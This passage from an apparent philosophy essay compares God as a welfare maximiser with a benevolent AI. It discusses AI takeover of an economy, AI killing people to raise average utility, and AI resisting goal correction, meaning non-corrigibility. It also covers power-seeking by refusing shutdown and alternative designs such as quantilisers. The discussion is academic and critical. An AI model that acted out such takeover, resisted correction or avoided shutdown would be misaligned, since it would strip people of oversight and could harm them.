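The results can also change if we consider what the agent would do rather than what it may do. Suppose it would choose N over C, C+ over N, and C+ over C. Scores of 2 for C+, 1 for N and 0 for C fit those choices, but they describe how the agent uses its freedom rather than what its goodness requires. If it would instead choose C over N, N over C+, and C+ over C, which its permissions also allow, its choices form a cycle and no function fits them either.

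### When a fitting function measures welfare

Even if some function fits the agent's choices, the agent may not be maximising welfare. McElwee (2020), in *The Ambitions of Consequentialism*, points out that a consequentialist has to say what makes an outcome good, and lists well-being, the glory of God and a well-ordered universe as candidates. A welfare function depends only on welfare levels, so a function that depended on either of the last two would not be a welfare function.

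Berdoz and Wattenhofer report that, under certain conditions, a ranking of states built from the preferences of a fixed group of people must follow some function of their welfare, in that a state with a higher score always ranks higher. One of the conditions is that a state ranks higher if everyone prefers it. Values other than welfare can then only break ties between states with equal scores. Leibniz's God gives variety a larger role than this, since he might give people reason even if it did them more harm than good.

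To say that an agent maximises welfare in any ordinary sense, we need a function that not only depends on welfare alone but also rises when some people become better off and nobody becomes worse off, or at least when everyone becomes better off. A constant function trivially depends on welfare alone, and so does one that scores a world at 1 if everyone in it lives at level 8 or above, and at 0 otherwise. As long as some world on the menu meets that standard, the second function fits Tucker's satisficer, who wants level 8 for everyone and has no further aim concerning welfare. But it gives the same score to a world where everyone lives at 8 and one where everyone lives at 800.

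The table applies these tests to the four positions.

| Position | Does a single function fit? | Does it measure welfare? |
|---|---|---|
| The agent must choose the best | Yes, if there is a best world | Yes if only happiness counts; no on Leibniz's measure |
| The agent may choose less | Yes for a fixed threshold or fixed weights; no if D and E are both permissible | A threshold ignores welfare above it; weights favour particular people |
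| Goodness is owed to individuals | Yes for a minimum that every life must reach; no for the agent choosing among P, Q and R | A minimum ignores welfare above it |
| The agent has no need to maximise | Yes, but only a constant, or a score for not intending evil | No |

Whether Robert Adams's view can be described as maximising depends on what "God may create D" means. If it means that God loves Ann and Bob so much that he would always choose D over E, the doubled weights fit his choices. They give Ann and Bob at level 9 twice the score of two strangers at level 9, so the function depends on whose welfare it is as well as how much there is. If it means that God is free to create either world, the pattern is the same as with N, C and C+. Suppose that he must prefer Ann and Bob at 9.5 to Ann and Bob at 9, but may still create E instead of either. E then corresponds to N, so no function fits.

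Koons's God fails the test for a similar reason if he has no duty to create people but should help those who exist. Marilyn Adams's requirement of a good life for everyone is easier to represent, because a world either meets it or doesn't, regardless of which other worlds are available.

On Murphy's view, God may leave Ann at level 2 even when he could raise her to 9 without sacrificing anything, so a function that fits what God is permitted to do can't score raising her above leaving her where she is. The prohibition on intending evil does affect the score, but not through welfare. If Wilson is right that God would raise Ann every time, a function that rises with her welfare could fit what God does, even though it would not fit what he is permitted to do.

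## Whether the argument carries over to a benevolent artificial agent

We can infer whether a perfect agent maximises anything only from its choices or its reasons. The designers of an artificial agent can instead choose a welfare function and try to build a system that maximises it. Economists have asked what such a system would do if it were very powerful, and a few philosophers have compared it with God.

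### Which welfare function to give it

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, consider a "transformative" AI, which could do every economically valuable task better than people and without their help. In their best scenario, an AI whose goals match human flourishing takes over the main decisions in a fully automated economy. It maximises

∫ e^(−ρt) u(C(t)) dt, from now onwards without end,

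where C(t) is consumption at time t, u is the utility people get from it, and ρ is a discount rate that gives later utility less weight. People can consume output now, or the AI can invest it to produce more later.

Growiec and Prettner then ask how the AI should combine the utilities of different people. They consider three functions, named after Jeremy Bentham, John Stuart Mill and John Rawls.

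| Function | What the AI maximises | What they expect it to do |
|---|---|---|
| Benthamite | Total utility | Create as many people as possible, with lives barely worth living |
| Millian | Average utility | Keep the population small, by anything from birth control to killing |
| Rawlsian | Utility of the worst-off person | Redistribute consumption until everyone has the same |

The Millian result is more alarming than anything averaging implies for a creator, because the AI would take charge of people who already exist. In World C, where one person is at level 21 and the other at level 1, killing the second person would raise the average among the living from 11 to 21. This follows only if the AI averages over whoever is alive at each moment, as Growiec and Prettner assume. If it averaged over everyone who ever exists, the victim would still count, and a shorter life would usually lower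 the average.

The Benthamite result doesn't follow if output is limited. Suppose machines produce 100 units of consumption regardless of population, and everyone gets an equal share. Someone who consumes c units has utility ln c (the natural logarithm of c), one of the utility functions Growiec and Prettner use. Utility is zero at 1 unit, the subsistence level.

| People | Consumption each | Utility each | Total utility |
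|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 4.61 | 4.6 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.30 | 23.0 |
| 37 | 2.7 | 0.99 | 36.8 |
| 90 | 1.1 | 0.11 | 9.5 |

The Benthamite AI would choose 37 people, each consuming 2.7 times the subsistence level. Ninety people with lives barely worth living would have much lower total welfare. Parfit's repugnant conclusion requires a far larger number of such people, which an agent with limited output may be unable to support. The Millian AI would choose one person, and so would the Rawlsian AI if it could control the size of the population.

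These results assume that C is consumption per person. In Growiec and Prettner's budget constraint, C is total consumption, and if the Millian function used that total, the number of people would not affect the score.

The three functions are special cases of a general formula in which one parameter sets the AI's aversion to inequality and another sets how much the number of people matters. Whatever parameter values the AI uses, some people would prefer different ones. Growiec and Prettner conclude that many people could fare badly even under an AI whose goals agree with human welfare in principle.

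### Barta's analogy with the divine attributes

Barta (2023), in *The Tri-Opti Compatibility Problem for Godlike Superintelligence*, a draft paper, doubts that an AI could be both as powerful and as good as possible. He replaces omnipotence, omniscience and perfect goodness with three physical counterparts, which he calls the "Tri-Opti" properties, and argues roughly as follows:

1. A godlike superintelligence would be as capable, as knowledgeable and as well aligned with ethics as a physical system can be.
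2. If, at the limit, some gain in capability or knowledge costs some alignment, no system can have all three properties.
3. At the limit, some gain does cost some alignment.
4. Therefore a godlike superintelligence cannot exist.

The argument relies on the *Pareto frontier*, the set of designs that nobody can improve in one respect without making them worse in another. Barta thinks that theologians can escape the corresponding argument about God, because they can always suppose a being without the limits that cause the problem. But engineers have to work within the laws of physics, which is why no heat engine is 100 per cent efficient.

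Barta defends step 3 partly by pointing out that a single trade-off would make it true, so a critic would have to rule out every possible one. He also describes how one might arise. The last piece of knowledge might require an experiment that destroys the experimenter. A system might discover that there are no moral truths and stop caring about morality, or become so powerful that it regards morality as a code for weaker beings. Barta says we should give these scenarios some credence because we can't disprove them. That is a reason to take step 3 seriously, but it falls well short of showing that step 3 is true.

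Even if step 3 is true, a well-aligned superintelligence may be possible. Suppose that the most capable design scores 10 for capability and 6 for alignment, while another scores 8 and 10. Neither is godlike in Barta's sense, but the second is as well aligned as any system can be and still very powerful. It could maximise welfare among the worlds it can bring about, though it could bring about fewer than the first. Barta's policy proposal, that nobody should try to build a superintelligence without an airtight proof that an aligned one is possible, therefore needs more support than this argument provides.

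His scenarios reverse Swinburne's view that an agent with perfect knowledge and freedom must also be good. Growiec and Prettner instead accept the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *orthogonality principle*, that any level of intelligence can be combined with any final goal. Gregory Kaebnick makes a similar point in The Hastings Center's *If AI Replaced God, What Could We Demand of It?*, using Plato's question of whether God chooses things because they are good or things are good because God chooses them. Believers can answer that God and goodness are inseparable, but Kaebnick thinks nobody can say this about an AI, since we can easily imagine it choosing something bad.

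### Scarcity

Koons argues that maximising makes sense only for an agent under constraints. An artificial agent would have them, since it would need energy and hardware and would have to divide its output between competing uses. In the example with 100 units of consumption, the Benthamite AI has a best option because output is limited.

Even if an AI can produce only limited welfare at each moment, there may be no best plan for an endless future. Growiec and Prettner think that output in an automated economy could grow by 20 to 30 per cent a year. In one of their utility functions, utility eventually grows about 0.3 times as fast as consumption, so if consumption grew by 20 per cent a year for ever, utility would grow by about 6 per cent a year. Their highest discount rate is 5 per cent, which is too low to keep total discounted utility finite. Many plans would then have infinite value, and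 the AI would have the same trouble ranking them as a creator has with infinite worlds.

Growiec and Prettner prefer utility functions with an upper limit, which avoid this problem as long as there is some discounting. In one of them, utility approaches 1 as consumption grows but never reaches it, much as in the bounded series of worlds, where an agent that stops short of the best loses very little. A perfect agent may be unable to discount in the same way. They say that a discount rate may reflect short-sightedness or fear of death, and a perfect agent would have neither.

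### Makers who misstate the goal

Unlike a perfect agent, an AI gets its goals from others, who may make mistakes. Korinek and Balwit divide the process into three steps: people have to work out what they want, convey it to the system, and rely on the system to turn it into the right actions. They give the example of a developer who designs a recommendation system to maximise users' engagement and is dismayed to find that it also increases political polarisation.

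Growiec and Prettner show how a small omission can be fatal. In their example, people need two kinds of goods, C₁ and C₂, but the AI's function counts only C₁. If C₂ includes fresh water or oxygen, providing it uses up resources and adds nothing to the score, so the AI provides as little as it can. A function can also count something it shouldn't, such as the supply of a new addictive drug that turns out to be deadly. In both cases, the AI does more harm as it gets better at maximising.

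An AI may also resist having its mistakes corrected, because a change to its goals would make it less likely to achieve the goals it has now. An AI that accepts such corrections is called *corrigible*. In Growiec and Prettner's model, an AI that takes over leads to human extinction or permanent disempowerment if it is misaligned from the start, or if it is aligned at first but not corrigible. If p is the probability of misalignment and r is the probability that an aligned AI is not corrigible, the probability of disaster after a takeover is

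p + (1 − p)r.

If p and r are both one half, which is one of their illustrations and not an estimate, the result is 75 per cent.

The possibility of error matters for the argument from evil. If terrible suffering continued under an AI that was supposed to maximise welfare, we could explain it by a mistake in the AI's goals. We can't explain suffering under a perfect agent in this way.

### Uncertainty about welfare

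Even careful designers would not know which function is correct. Growiec and Prettner acknowledge that nobody knows the true form of u or how to combine different people's consumption. A perfect agent would know both, if there are facts about them.

Korinek and Balwit describe an ideal in which society has a complete ranking of the options and the AI follows it. A perfect altruist who carried out society's preferences could also achieve this ideal. But if the altruist misjudged those preferences, or if people changed their minds, the altruist would become a dictator. Korinek and Balwit see this as a serious risk where no democratic process can correct the mistake.

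They think people disagree too much for the ideal to be achievable, and that an AI should instead follow a partial ranking containing only the judgements on which people generally agree, such as that saving lives is good. Koons's God also has only a partial ranking, but this is because some goods are incommensurable. The AI's ranking has gaps because people disagree, and they may be able to fill some of those gaps through politics.

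Uncertainty also restores Simon's original case for satisficing, since an AI, unlike a perfect agent, may lack the information to find the best option.

Spinoza's argument that a perfect being has no purposes, because it lacks nothing, doesn't obviously apply to an AI. An AI depends on electricity and computer chips, so it is not complete in itself, and someone who accepts Spinoza's reasoning about God could still think that an AI can have aims.

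### Designs that do not maximise

In 2015 Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed an alternative to maximising called a *quantiliser*. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), the motivation was that a utility function may leave out things the operators care about. For example, a system that maximises stock market winnings may not take into account whether it causes a crash.

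A quantiliser starts from a *base distribution*, which gives the probability of each action under some familiar way of behaving, such as copying people. It ranks the actions by expected utility and picks one at random from the top fraction, q. *Embedded Agency* (2019) illustrates the advantage of random choice using a large heap of apples, only one of which is rotten. Suppose that one of 1,000 equally likely actions is a disaster that the utility function mistakenly ranks first.

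| Method | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|
| Pick any action at random | 0.1% |
| Pick at random from the top 10% | 1% |
| Pick the highest-scoring action | 100% |

A quantiliser makes no action more than 1/q times as likely as it was in the base distribution. With q at 10 per cent, a disaster can become at most ten times as likely. A smaller q gives results that score higher on the utility function, but less protection if the function is wrong.

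This protection depends on a fairly safe base distribution, and it may not last. *Embedded Agency* raises the question of how to estimate the expected error and choose an acceptable level of risk. It adds that a quantiliser has no special reason to keep quantilising when it improves itself or builds new agents. If the highest-ranked actions include building a maximiser, the quantiliser may well build one.

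A further worry is that quantilising may not remove an agent's tendency to seek power. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) analyses choice from a top quantile as well as choice of the best option, and a simple example suggests why the tendency may remain. Suppose an agent can reach one outcome if it lets people switch it off and nine if it doesn't, and its utility function ranks the ten outcomes in a random order. A maximiser will end up with one of the nine outcomes 90 per cent of the time. So will an agent that picks at random from its top two, because each outcome is equally likely to be among them. The example doesn't apply to an agent with a correct welfare function, because its ranking is not random. How to train a quantiliser is also an open problem, according to a comment on Forethought's newsletter.

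In *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation*, Dima, Fischer and colleagues (2024) have the agent's designers choose several measures and specify an *aspiration set*, the acceptable combinations of expected totals, instead of giving the agent a single quantity to rank actions by. For example, the agent might have to buy ten pieces of fruit, in any mixture of apples and oranges, for at most one euro each. At each step, it chooses an action and a new aspiration for what follows, so that the expected totals stay within the original set. If the original aspiration is achievable at the start, a suitable version of the algorithm guarantees that the agent meets it in expectation.

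An agent can meet a target in expectation even if no possible outcome equals the target. Suppose the target is an expected total of exactly 5, and one action yields 3 and another yields 9. The agent can meet the target by taking the first action with probability 2/3 and the second with probability 1/3. It could also meet the target with a gamble that gives 0 half the time and 10 the other half. If these numbers measured people's welfare, we would want to exclude gambles that might end in disaster. Dima and colleagues suggest that, because there are usually many policies that meet the target, designers can make the agent choose cautiously among them.

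This agent is hard to redescribe as a maximiser of expected utility. The expected utility of a random mixture lies between the utilities of the options in it, so it can't be higher than both. But the agent with a target of 5 accepts the mixture of 3 and 9 and rejects each on its own. A function could still score whole policies as acceptable or unacceptable, though it would only restate the target. The design can also form part of a larger system that does maximise. Dima and colleagues mention that a higher level might pursue some maximum and hand limited tasks to lower levels.

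These designs give little support to the view that a perfect agent may choose less than the best. A quantiliser resembles the Howard-Snyders' Jove, who picks at random among acceptable worlds. Rowe asked why Jove didn't set a higher standard. The designers of a quantiliser can answer that errors in the utility function could cause more harm under a higher standard. Jove makes no such errors, so he would need a different answer.

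### A friendly master

Suppose that the designers get everything right and the AI maximises the correct welfare function. The philosopher Robert Sparrow argues that we still shouldn't want it to exist. Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, sets out his argument, which draws on Philip Pettit's republican theory of freedom. On this theory, you are unfree if someone has the power to interfere in your choices without your permission or control, even if they never use it. A horse whose rider lets it go where it likes is still not free. The argument runs as follows:

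1. We should want to be free.
2. If so, we should not want anything to dominate us.
3. A friendly superintelligence could interfere in our choices, and we could not control it, so it would dominate us.
4. Therefore we should not want a friendly superintelligence to exist.

Sparrow argues that the AI's friendliness would not remove the problem, because a benevolent dictator is still a dictator. He thinks it would not be enough for the AI to ask people what they want, since citizens ultimately control a government only if they can overthrow it. He also uses Pettit's "eyeball test", on which free people can look each other in the eye as equals, and argues that people could not be the equals of a superintelligence.

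Luck replies that all of this applies to God. God could interfere in our choices, we could neither control nor overthrow him, and we are not his equals. Someone who accepts Sparrow's argument should therefore also want God not to exist. Luck expects this to trouble people who would like there to be a God, whether or not they believe in one.

Luck thinks they should reject the first premise. He imagines that, with an AI's help, people acquire technologies that corrupt them, and they decide to attack every alien civilisation that might threaten their luxury. In one future, the AI can't act against human interests, and humanity destroys or dominates all other sentient life. In another, the AI stops the attack. The second future is better, although its AI dominates people. Luck concludes that we should want to be *optimally* free, meaning as free as we can be while something could still interfere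 for the right reasons. He compares this with Anca Gheaus's view that parents should dominate their children as little as possible, but must dominate them somewhat to care for them properly.

Luck's example of the aliens shows that it matters whose welfare the function includes. An AI that counted only human welfare might help with the attack, whereas one that counted everyone's would have a strong reason to prevent it. But the example is extreme, and it doesn't show that people should accept an AI with power over their ordinary choices. Luck is not confident that a friendly superintelligence would be the right kind of agent to have such power.

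Whether Sparrow's objection still applies to an AI with a correct welfare function depends on why freedom matters. If domination is bad because it makes people's lives worse, a correct function already includes that loss. Suppose everyone would live at level 6 without the AI and at level 9 with it, before we subtract the harm of domination. If that harm is 2, people are better off with the AI, at level 7. If it is 4, they are worse off, at level 5, and an AI that maximised their welfare would give up its power if it could, whereas an essentially omnipotent God could not give up power.

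If people have a claim not to live under a master, however well their lives go, the objection applies in full to a benevolent AI. A function of welfare levels can't express this claim, because two worlds can have the same levels even though people are free in only one of them. A more accurate function would still give people no control over the agent using it. People might give their permission before anyone builds the AI, which nobody could do in God's case. But their descendants would not have agreed, and could not withdraw the permission their ancestors gave.
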